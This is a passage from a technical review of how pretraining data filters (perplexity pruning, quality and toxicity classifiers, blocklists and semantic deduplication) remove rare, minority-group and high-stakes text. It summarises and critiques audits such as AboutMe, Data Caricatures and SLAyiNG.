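*When Less is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity pruning on 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl. The researchers kept between 10% and 70% of the data and measured how well the resulting models predicted held-out text from the same crawl. Keeping text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best, and keeping the text with the lowest perplexity worked worst. With a reference model of 52 billion parameters, the middle half of the data gave a test perplexity about 1% better than the full dataset did. They also tried EL2N, averaged over the tokens of each text,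 and it did about as well as random pruning.

Marion and colleagues joined all documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one score could cover several unrelated pages. This affects rare texts because a short, valuable post is kept or pruned along with the other text in its sequence.

A year later, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) showed in *Perplexed by Perplexity* that the best band depends on the dataset. They used a reference model of only 125 million parameters and tested two datasets. The Pile combines 22 sources and is about 16% general web text, while Dolma is about 81% Common Crawl. The table shows the average score of one-billion-parameter models on 33 question-answering tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

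| Data kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

So the best pruning rule for the Pile would have kept a rare text with high perplexity, but the best rule for Dolma might have removed it.

These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and later work gives less reason to expect that a single perplexity range is best to keep. *SynthCoder*, a 2025 paper on code completion, describes a much lighter cut that removes only the lowest and highest 5% of samples by perplexity. Its developers repeat the scoring for each base model because the same sample scores differently under different models. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared perplexity with an estimate of how much each code sample helps on particular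 tasks. On several tasks, samples with low or high perplexity seemed more helpful than those in the middle, but the differences were so small that perplexity identified useful samples poorly.

Larger models may also need less filtering of any kind. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the loss curves for unfiltered and filtered web data crossed as models grew, and they crossed earlier for larger models. The experiment filtered with simple rules and a text classifier, so it is only indirect evidence about perplexity pruning. If the result also holds for perplexity pruning, developers of large models would gain less from a method that also removes rare text.

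### Specialist text that disappeared

Ankner and colleagues also checked how pruning changed the mix of sources. In the Pile, the shares of two web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical papers from PubMed Central each fell by at least a factor of three. A threefold fall means a retention ratio of about 0.33. Since the rule kept half the data overall, at most about a sixth of the text from each of these three sources survived.

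The rule that did this kept high-perplexity text, so the papers and code it deleted were predictable to the reference model, which is perhaps surprising for specialist writing. Ankner and colleagues don't explain why. Two plausible reasons are that code and scientific papers repeat fixed formats, and that the reference model had trained on a random sample of the Pile, which contains a lot of both. On Dolma, where the best rule kept medium-perplexity text, the share of technical sources also fell, but less sharply.

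This loss did not show in the average scores. For the three-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, pruning raised the average from 18.63 to 20.67 but lowered the score on symbolic problem solving from 4.88 to 2.91. On Dolma, that score fell from 4.40 to 3.30. These scores are close to what guessing would give, so the drops are only weak evidence of lost ability. Ankner and colleagues did not test pruned models on tasks that match the deleted sources, leaving that to future work.

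### Why unusual text and garbled text score alike

A text has high perplexity whenever the reference model predicts it poorly, whatever the reason. Dialect and slang use words and grammar that may be uncommon in the model's training data. A specialist report can contain terms that are rare in that data, and an account of a strange accident can combine familiar words in ways that never appear there. Garbled text is hard to predict because it has little pattern to learn.

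No perplexity cutoff can be relied on to separate spam from research. Marion and colleagues print samples from the 10% of texts with the highest perplexity under a reference model trained on Wikipedia. The samples include casino spam that begins "On the net betting houses include was able to offer followers" and an awkwardly worded summary of research on lighter concrete floors. Website terms of service had very low perplexity under the 52-billion-parameter model.

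How surprising a text seems depends on the reference model's training data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented in open pretraining corpora, so a reference model trained on them will probably predict it less well than mainstream English. A model trained only on Wikipedia learns from mostly formal, edited prose. Marion and colleagues found that such a model produced better rankings than one trained on Common Crawl, with a best result 0.69% better in test perplexity. But they measured an average over web text, which is little evidence of the effect on dialect speakers. The AboutMe audit of web filters, covered in the next section, includes a Wikipedia-trained perplexity scorer.

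Like the difficulty scores, perplexity doesn't measure how harmful a mistake on an example would be. The farewell message from the helpline uses everyday words, so it might get an ordinary score. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a judgment is a minority view, because the formula doesn't include annotators' labels. Some developers nevertheless apply perplexity cutoffs to preference pairs too.

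### Queer slang in the Dolma pipeline

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) links the scores in a real data pipeline to how well the resulting model handles rare language. The researchers collected sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. The public version has 3,405 sentences that annotators judged harmless. The researchers measured how well a model predicts these sentences in bits per byte, which uses the same log-probability as perplexity but divides by the text's length in bytes. This makes models with different tokenisers comparable, and a lower value means a better fit.

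Models trained on Dolma predicted the slang sentences less well than standard-English versions of them. Across models trained on 25 data mixes, predictions were worst for nonbinary and drag slang. They were also worse for terms from Black, African-American and Latine communities than for terms with no listed ethnic origin.

Veloso and colleagues then asked whether Dolma's own filters might be responsible. For every slang term with at least ten sentences, they compared the scores that Dolma's quality and toxicity filters give those sentences with the bits per byte of a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma. Quality scores correlated negatively with bits per byte, so the model fitted terms with low quality scores worse. (They write that filtering leads to lower bits per byte, which contradicts this correlation.) Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with bits per byte. The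 researchers suggest that quality filters, more than toxicity filters, may be keeping queer slang out of the training data.

The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers scored their own sentences, not Dolma's documents, so they didn't count how much slang the filters had removed. The correlation could also arise because unfamiliar words lower the quality score and are hard to predict even for a model trained on unfiltered data. Separating these explanations would require training one model with the low-scoring documents and another without them. The toxicity result doesn't rule out an effect from toxicity filters either. Dolma's classifier marked 7.81% of the harmless sentences as toxic, and a filter could delete most documents containing a few of the terms without producing a correlation across all the terms.

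A further experiment supports part of the explanation. Veloso and colleagues further trained a one-billion-parameter model on 80% of their sentences, and its bits per byte fell from 1.61 to 1.34. Training on more slang therefore improves the fit, as expected if filtering had made slang scarce.

But text that contains a group's words wasn't necessarily written by the group. Across the 25 data mixes, models that fitted the slang better tended to score as slightly more biased against queer people (correlation −0.34, with a confidence interval that just included zero). Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the slang in web data comes from outsiders or from hostile posts. A developer who checks retention by searching for slang terms could therefore find an acceptable retention ratio and still have lost most of the community's own writing.

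### Counting tokens instead of predicting them

Scoring a large corpus with a language model is expensive. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replace the model with a table of token frequencies. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of all tokens in the corpus that are the token *x*. For each document *d*, they compute

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{x \in d}\ln p(x), \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{std}_{x \in d}\,p(x)$$

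The first number is low when a document consists of rare tokens. The second depends on how the document mixes very common words, such as "the", with less common ones, so a bare list of nouns gets an unusual value. The method computes the median of each number and deletes the documents farthest from either median until half the data remains.

Filtering about 6 billion tokens of Dolma took 15 minutes with the token filter, compared with 216 GPU hours with perplexity. Models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.20 across 20 benchmarks after token filtering and 8.22 after perplexity pruning. Most of the gain came from language understanding and symbolic problem solving. In symbolic problem solving, models scored 11.13 with the token filter and 7.91 with perplexity, but 13.22 with neither. Seo and colleagues attribute the lower scores after filtering to both filters removing some of the small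 amount of code and mathematics in the data.

Pruning by word counts may keep more texts with rare vocabulary than pruning by perplexity, depending on how densely that vocabulary occurs. Seo and colleagues inserted invented terms, each made of two rare tokens, into 1,000 ordinary blocks of 512 tokens, and kept texts whose word-count scores fell in the middle half. All the blocks survived with six terms inserted, 91% with eight, and 67% with nine. The title of a Wikipedia article appears about once per block of its text, so a long document that mentions a rare disease a few times should survive pruning.

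The test is less reassuring for short texts and for documents full of jargon. One such term makes up 10% of a 20-token message, whereas nine make up only 3.5% of a 512-token block. A frequency table also penalizes repetition, because it gives a drug's name the same low value at every mention. A language model can often predict the name after its first appearance, which lowers the perplexity. Slang that reuses ordinary words, such as "mother" or "read", should do better under word counts, which ignore context. These comparisons follow from the formulas, but Seo and colleagues did not test them.

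When researchers added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus and marked the most extreme 10% of documents for removal, nearly all the Chinese was marked. When the added Chinese text exceeded 20%, it was marked about as often as chance would predict. With Turkish at 1%, about half was marked, which gives a retention ratio of roughly 0.55.

Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that the text is noise because a model can't learn a language from so little of it. But their experiment measured only what the filter marked, not what a model could learn. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned tasks that were too infrequent for smaller ones, so how much text is too little depends on the model, while the token counts are the same for every model.

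Developers can change the standard by changing the text they count. When Seo and colleagues computed frequencies on an equal mixture of Dolma and GitHub code, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the average from 9.20 to 9.48. This might also protect crisis conversations or incident reports, but only if developers already know which rare text they want to keep and have a collection of it.

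## Pruning by quality and toxicity classifiers

A quality classifier, unlike a perplexity scorer, estimates whether a text looks more like examples that developers have chosen as good or more like ordinary web pages. Developers often combine it with a blocklist, which deletes pages containing certain words, and a toxicity classifier, which scores how hateful or offensive a text is. Several teams have checked whose text these filters remove, and the results depend heavily on the examples or words that the developers started from.

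### Building a quality classifier

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose reference texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or books. They take an equal number of texts from a raw web crawl and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier then gives every web page a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference set. The developers train the language model on only the highest-scoring fraction of pages.

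Nobody judges the web pages to be bad. They serve as negative examples only because they come from the crawl, and many of them are perfectly good. If the classifier were perfect, its score for a text *x* would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where *p*ref and *p*web are the probabilities of the text in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose first-person accounts of a mental health crisis make up 0.01% of the web and 0.001% of the reference texts. If nothing else distinguishes them, they score 0.001/0.011, or 0.09. A kind of text that is equally rare in both sets scores 0.5, and one that is ten times as common in the reference texts scores 0.91, however rare it is. So rarity alone doesn't lower a quality score. A rare kind of text is at risk when the developers' reference texts contain even less of it than the web does.

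To test the effect of stricter filtering, Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages filtered with several different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but it didn't always make the models better at predicting the reference texts. The researchers sorted the documents in one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by quality score. As filtering became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top-scoring group, but their loss on the bottom-scoring group rose sharply.

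This is direct evidence that a model can get worse at the kinds of text a filter scores low, even when developers had judged that text to be good and a benchmark shows an improvement. The low-scoring documents were those most like ordinary web pages. The experiment didn't single out rare or high-stakes text.

### How FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ

Two widely used datasets show how much the choice of good examples matters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to the 3.8 trillion of DCLM-Baseline, usually shortened to DCLM.

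For FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama-3-70B rated a sample of pages for educational value, and the developers trained a classifier to reproduce its ratings. The definition of quality comes from the instructions given to Llama rather than from a set of reference texts. DCLM follows the usual procedure more closely. Its good examples are OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

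*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov et al., 2025) compared FineWeb-Edu and DCLM by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU (37.5% against 35.5%) and ARC (57.5% against 53.5%). Training on DCLM gave higher scores on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag (62.3% against 60.1%) and CommonsenseQA (40.1% against 36.2%). The paper attributes these differences to FineWeb-Edu's focus on educational material and DCLM's more conversational style.

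Neither definition considers how high the stakes are. A page explaining the signs of an overdose might score well under both because it teaches something and answers a question. A forum post by someone who has just overdosed does neither and would probably score low. This is a guess based on how developers built the classifiers, since none of these papers tested such posts.

Developers usually choose a classifier by training models on the data each one selects and comparing benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that details of the filtering model could move a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU from 35% to 44%. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. Benchmarks are therefore a sensible guide to average performance, but kinds of text that no benchmark covers don't influence the choice of classifier.

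Filtering also removes most of the data. When *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* applied the DCLM pipeline to a sample of the same pool, simple rules and an English-language filter left 13% of the data. Removing duplicates and applying the quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%.

### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

Unlike a classifier, a blocklist needs no training. C4, an early web dataset that later projects often reuse, excludes every page that contained any word from a list of "bad words". FineWeb's blocklist contains the addresses of adult websites instead, so this filter doesn't depend on the words on a page.

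A word blocklist is most likely to delete long documents, because one listed word is enough to remove a page. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and the words occur independently. A 100-word post then has about a 1% chance of deletion, and a 5,000-word article has about a 39% chance. Perplexity filters, by contrast, are most likely to remove short texts.

Word-list filters also remove pages regardless of their purpose. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that such lists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. Pages that teach parents to recognise sexual abuse, or patients to recognise an infection, may use the same words. These pages would be high-stakes, but none of the audits in this section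 counted them. Developers also filter fine-tuning data with string-matching rules, which can delete refusals.

Toxicity classifiers score text, and developers choose the cutoff. Dolma's classifier was trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Classifiers can in principle take context into account, but they still wrongly flag some useful text. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping the rough skin off a wart to examine it. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence because removing it would lose health information for people with the condition.

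### Text written by a group

Audits of these classifiers need separate checks for text by a minority group, text about the group, and opinions that most people don't share, because a text can belong to one category without belonging to the others. A newspaper profile of a transgender athlete may be written by someone who isn't transgender, and a transgender engineer may write a post about bridges. Both texts may contain only opinions that most people share. Most audits cover only one of the first two categories.

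In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description. They trained it on 240 million words of positive examples, drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared, and 240 million words of negative examples from Common Crawl. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 high schools across the United States, and compared each school's average score with census data.

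Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. With other characteristics held constant, the average score rose by only one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, every 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or every doubling of home values. By these figures, the combined effect could still be large. A school in a fully urban county would score about 11 points above one in a fully rural county if the share of adults with a degree in its area were also 30 points higher and homes were worth four times as much. Together, the measured characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools.

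Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Personal accounts of a crisis may therefore score low, because they tend to be short and in the first person, although school newspapers are a poor proxy for them.

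Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in score between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sites and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the quality score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to prompt personal stories. The classifier was trained only to recognize text that resembles its reference texts, so it had learned which subjects and styles are typical of them.

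In a larger audit, *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern across the web. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator, and extracted the creators' occupations and other social roles, interests and locations from those pages. They ran ten quality and English-language filters on another random page from each site. To compare filters with different scales, they looked at which kinds of sites were removed most often when each filter cut roughly the lowest-scoring 10%, and which were kept most often when it kept only the top 10%.

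Removing the 10% of pages that the GPT-3 classifier scored lowest deleted 33% of pages by home inspectors, a retention ratio of 0.67/0.90, or 0.74. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "mama" or "momma". When a classifier trained on pages shared on Reddit kept only the top 10% of pages, it kept 43% of those by game developers, a retention ratio of 4.3. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower. But pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to benefit from professional editing.

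The audit also compared two ways of using Wikipedia as a standard, a quality classifier and a perplexity scorer. Their average scores across 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.382, whereas the perplexity scorer's correlation with fastText, a filter meant to recognise English, was 0.860. The quality classifier removed the most pages about cleaning services and homes, while the perplexity scorer removed the most from fashion sites and online shops.

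This difference may come from the formulas. A perplexity scorer measures only how probable a text is under a model of Wikipedia, so it gives bad scores to lists of product names. A classifier compares Wikipedia with the web, so it lowers the score of pages that are much more common on the web than on Wikipedia, such as advertisements for cleaning services, even if they are written in ordinary, predictable English. A developer who switches from one method to the other can therefore lose a different set of rare texts, even with the same reference corpus.

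Several filters were more likely to remove pages associated with Asia. CLD2, another English-language filter, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with other languages, and on others the filter misclassified English text as another language because it contained foreign names. Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender, because people state them less often on such pages and the risk of misidentifying them is higher.

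### Filters and African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (2025) used an automatic detector to look for African American Language, a variety that many African Americans use, in 12 pretraining datasets. It found the variety in as little as 0.007% of documents, excluding FineWeb-Edu, which it treated as a special case because that dataset is so heavily filtered. Two comparisons in the paper's counts can be used to calculate a retention ratio.

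Without its blocklist, C4 has 395 million documents, of which the detector marked 447,032 as African American Language. With the blocklist, it has 365 million, of which the detector marked 280,604. The blocklist thus kept 92% of all documents but 63% of the marked ones, for a retention ratio of 0.68. Before filtering, the most frequently detected feature was the omission of a form of "to be", as in "he running". This feature was far less common in the text that remained.

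The quality classifier behind FineWeb-Edu seems to have had a much larger effect. The detector marked about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. Since FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, dividing the second share by the first gives a retention ratio of about 0.03.

That figure probably overstates the loss of genuine African American Language, because the detector was often wrong. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the language in 45% of texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a classifier for educational value should remove. Among texts from the filtered version of C4 that did contain the features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native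 speaker. Some were imitations that companies had posted on social media.

The researchers also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and mainstream white American English. Thirteen gave higher average scores to the mainstream English. The paper singles out two exceptions, both of which used Wikipedia among their reference texts, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. The researchers selected documents with a detector probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the annotators had found the fewest genuine examples in C4. The African American Language documents were also about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that short texts scored lower in their study.

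A second test used recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics, which were more reliable material. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. But the test included no mainstream English for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters disadvantage speakers of African American Language. The blocklist result is stronger evidence, though it also depends on the detector. That result fits with Veloso and colleagues' finding that queer slang with low quality scores was harder for a model trained on Dolma to predict.

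### Text about a group

In an audit published in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on sentences that mention people by gender or region, taken from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. Two filters were word lists: Hatebase, which contains slurs, and Shutterstock, a list of sexual terms used for C4. The other two were classifiers, Dolma's and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, models that screen prompts and replies once a chatbot is in use. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

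| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock (word list) | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma (classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Hatebase (word list) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often, but only one of the four filters did. Hatebase flagged them less often because its list doesn't include slurs against transgender people. Which groups a word list affects depends on the words in it, and Hatebase flagged 15.1% of sentences mentioning Western Europe, about twice its rate for other regions. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, particularly transgender people, but its own figures for the filters don't fit that conclusion.

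Two newer models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed moderately well with the Shutterstock word list (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5), and better than they did with any other filter. A developer who replaced the list with one of these models might therefore still remove many of the same sentences.

According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not all transgender mentions. That choice alone can create a difference between groups. Suppose Shutterstock flags 50 of 1,000 mentions of each group, and the other filters flag 50 further cisgender mentions but only 15 further transgender ones. Shutterstock's rate is then 50% for cisgender mentions and 77% for transgender ones, although it removed the same number from each group. The base of the percentages is also unclear. If every sentence counted had been flagged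 by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. The two students agreed on 85% of decisions (kappa = 0.46).

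This doesn't mean that 88.5% of what filters delete is harmless, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline or harmless than those that every system flags. Two students also can't represent how different communities judge harm, but their comments help show what useful text filters might remove. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). Another 16 were first-person testimony.

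Similar problems occur with pictures. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter for DataComp, a project that collects images from the web with their captions. The filter uses OpenAI's CLIP model to convert each image and caption into vectors, and keeps the pairs whose vectors are most similar, which in this audit were the top 30% of 12.8 million. It kept captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" less often than captions with other identity words. CLIP wasn't trained to detect toxicity, so a filter can remove text about a group even when it isn't meant to screen for offensive content.

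The researchers also used Amazon's face recognition software to guess the gender of people in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures classed as male than as female, and afterwards 63.9% more. They call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller. This didn't happen to every small group. When they sorted the faces by race with a different method, the filter kept pictures classed as Asian least often, but it kept those classed as Black or Latino more often than those classed as white, the largest group. All these labels are a model's guesses about who appears in a picture, not who took it.

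### The case for filtering

Quality filtering has large, well-measured benefits that are hard for a developer with a fixed budget to give up. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on DCLM reached 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model trained on open data, with 40% less computation. Penedo and colleagues report much better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning after filtering for educational content.

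Removing toxic text has benefits too. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that toxicity filtering reduced the unsafe text that models produced but also lowered their benchmark performance. Filters can also protect the groups whose mentions they remove. In *Data Caricatures*, the annotators found stereotypes in a smaller share of the African American Language texts after the blocklist was applied, although they hardly ever agreed on which texts were stereotyped. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators wanted to remove 41 sentences that treated sex workers as commodities, and all four filters had missed the one the paper quotes. A higher retention ratio for text about a group is therefore not always better. Lucy and colleagues add that some people would rather not have their writing used for training at all.

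Quality filtering may become less useful as training computation grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, from May 2026, compared a pool of about 670 million unfiltered tokens with five filtered versions of it, including one made with the full DCLM pipeline. The researchers trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the data when it ran out, and measured how well they predicted three collections of mostly clean text. With little computation, the unfiltered data gave the worst results. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered data gave better results than all five filtered versions.

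The researchers also added web documents with their words in random order to the training data. For most of the amounts they tried, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these documents than without them. They suggest that large models can separate bad data from good and still learn something from the bad data, such as which words occur together.

Few developers can use this result yet, because the training needed for unfiltered data to overtake filtered data grows faster than the size of the pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool but about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion tokens. For the whole 240-trillion-token pool, the researchers project that unfiltered data would overtake lightly filtered data at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs.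 They also measured average prediction, not rare knowledge or toxic output, so although the experiment shows that discarded pages can be useful to a large model, it doesn't show that keeping them all is safe.

### Dissenting views and rare facts in rejected pages

None of these audits measured how filters affect minority preferences. A quality classifier responds to subject and style, so an unpopular opinion written like a newspaper column could score higher than a popular one written in slang. The nearest evidence is from Stranisci and colleagues, whose annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints. The paper's printed example, an attack on the Democratic Party over asylum, passed all four filters, but all three guardrails flagged it. However, a political statement on a web page may not be a minority view, and it differs from a consistent judgment by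 a minority of annotators.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, instead looked for disagreements about facts. They searched web pages with low DCLM classifier scores for conflicting statements. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives it as 27 August. They kept a conflict only if independent public sources supported both versions and human reviewers approved it. The result, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions that models must answer from memory.

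The benchmark shows that pages rejected by a quality filter can contain facts worth checking, including some that few other pages mention. The best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did much worse, averaging 5.5% complete answers.

Filtering alone can't be blamed for these gaps, because every answer also had support outside the rejected pages, often from well-known sources such as Wikipedia, so a model could have learned it elsewhere. Pan and colleagues also didn't know what most of the models had trained on, so they counted how many pages in their own collection supported each version. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common version was associated with an increase of 15 percentage points in answers that gave both versions. More support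 for the more common version was mainly associated with giving at least one correct answer. If that relationship is causal, a filter that removes the few pages with the less common version could leave a model that can answer the question but can't report that the sources disagree.

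## Pruning for diversity and removing near-duplicates

Error scores, perplexity and quality classifiers evaluate each example separately, whereas diversity methods compare examples with each other. Some of these methods delete examples that closely resemble others. Others choose a subset so that every example in the dataset is close to one that is kept. Both approaches protect an isolated rare example, because it resembles little else. But they can reduce a small group of similar rare examples to a single one, and they can delete a dangerous message because it closely resembles a harmless one.

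### Removing near-duplicates

Semantic deduplication looks for examples with nearly the same content, even if the words or pixels differ. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a widely used version with four steps:

1. Convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained model that places similar examples close together.
2. Group the embeddings into thousands of clusters, so that only examples in the same cluster need comparing.
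3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair in a cluster, and treat the pair as duplicates if

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

4. From each group of duplicates, keep the example least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings, and a larger ε deletes more. NVIDIA's data curation documentation describes the same procedure but doesn't specify which duplicate to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports removing about 30% of a video dataset this way, keeping the highest-resolution copy.

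Abbas and colleagues found that average accuracy hardly depends on which duplicate is kept. When they kept a random one from each group, accuracy on ImageNet was 66.90%, the same as with their default rule. They adjusted the threshold ε until the dataset reached the size they wanted, so ε doesn't reflect a judgment about which differences matter.

Web data is very repetitive. In LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned images, one cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Deleting half the dataset lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.47 points. Deleting 37% improved results on about 20 of 30 tasks and substantially hurt about three. Removing duplicates may matter more for stronger models because, according to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts with the same meaning produce increasingly similar gradients as models become more capable, and so act more like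 exact copies.

Deduplication always keeps an example with no neighbour above the similarity threshold. If a run keeps half the dataset, isolated examples have a retention ratio of 2. Deduplication therefore protects Feldman's singletons well, unless other examples have similar embeddings. It protects isolated garbage equally well. Some prompt-selection methods explicitly exempt isolated prompts from pruning.

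Deduplication is riskier for small groups of examples. In C4, Abbas and colleagues found that even strict thresholds flagged templated texts that differed only in a few words, such as a name or a place. Accident reports often follow a template too. If forty reports use the same form and differ only in which part failed, deduplication could keep just one of them, or 2.5%. An important difference can be as small as one digit, as in the conflicting pages about Mother Teresa's birthday.

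In *CuraWeb*, a study that built a two-trillion-token web corpus, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed similarity thresholds delete specialist documents because these share so much terminology. They estimate that 37.5% of matches with a similarity of 0.99 or more were false positives. They instead give each match points and add up the points for each document. A match at 0.99 or more counts for 8 points, and a document is redundant only if its total exceeds 10.

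One close match is therefore no longer enough to delete a document, and false positives in the top band fell to 28.03%. This change would save both documents in an isolated pair, but it would do little for the forty accident reports, because any report with two matches in the top band already has 16 points.

### When one word makes the difference

Suppose a helpline's dataset contains these four messages:

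- *Unfinished*: "I haven't taken the whole packet of tablets", from someone asking about leftover antibiotics.
- *Paraphrase*: "I didn't finish all my pills", from someone with the same question.
- *Overdose*: "I've taken the whole packet of tablets", from someone who needs an ambulance.
- *Farewell*: the message about finding a home for the cat.

The table gives their cosine similarities. The values 0.88 and 0.96 are real measurements for other sentences, described below, and the rest are invented.

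| | Unfinished | Paraphrase | Overdose | Farewell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfinished | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Overdose | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Farewell | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.95, deduplication treats the overdose message and the unfinished message as copies and deletes one of them. It keeps the farewell message and the paraphrase, which really is redundant. With a threshold of 0.84, it groups all three tablet messages together and keeps only one. If that group also held 97 more messages about leftover antibiotics, a random choice would keep the overdose message 1% of the time.

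*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than they placed the paraphrase, and the ninth placed both equally close. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, six models would merge the headline with its negation, while only one would merge it with the paraphrase.

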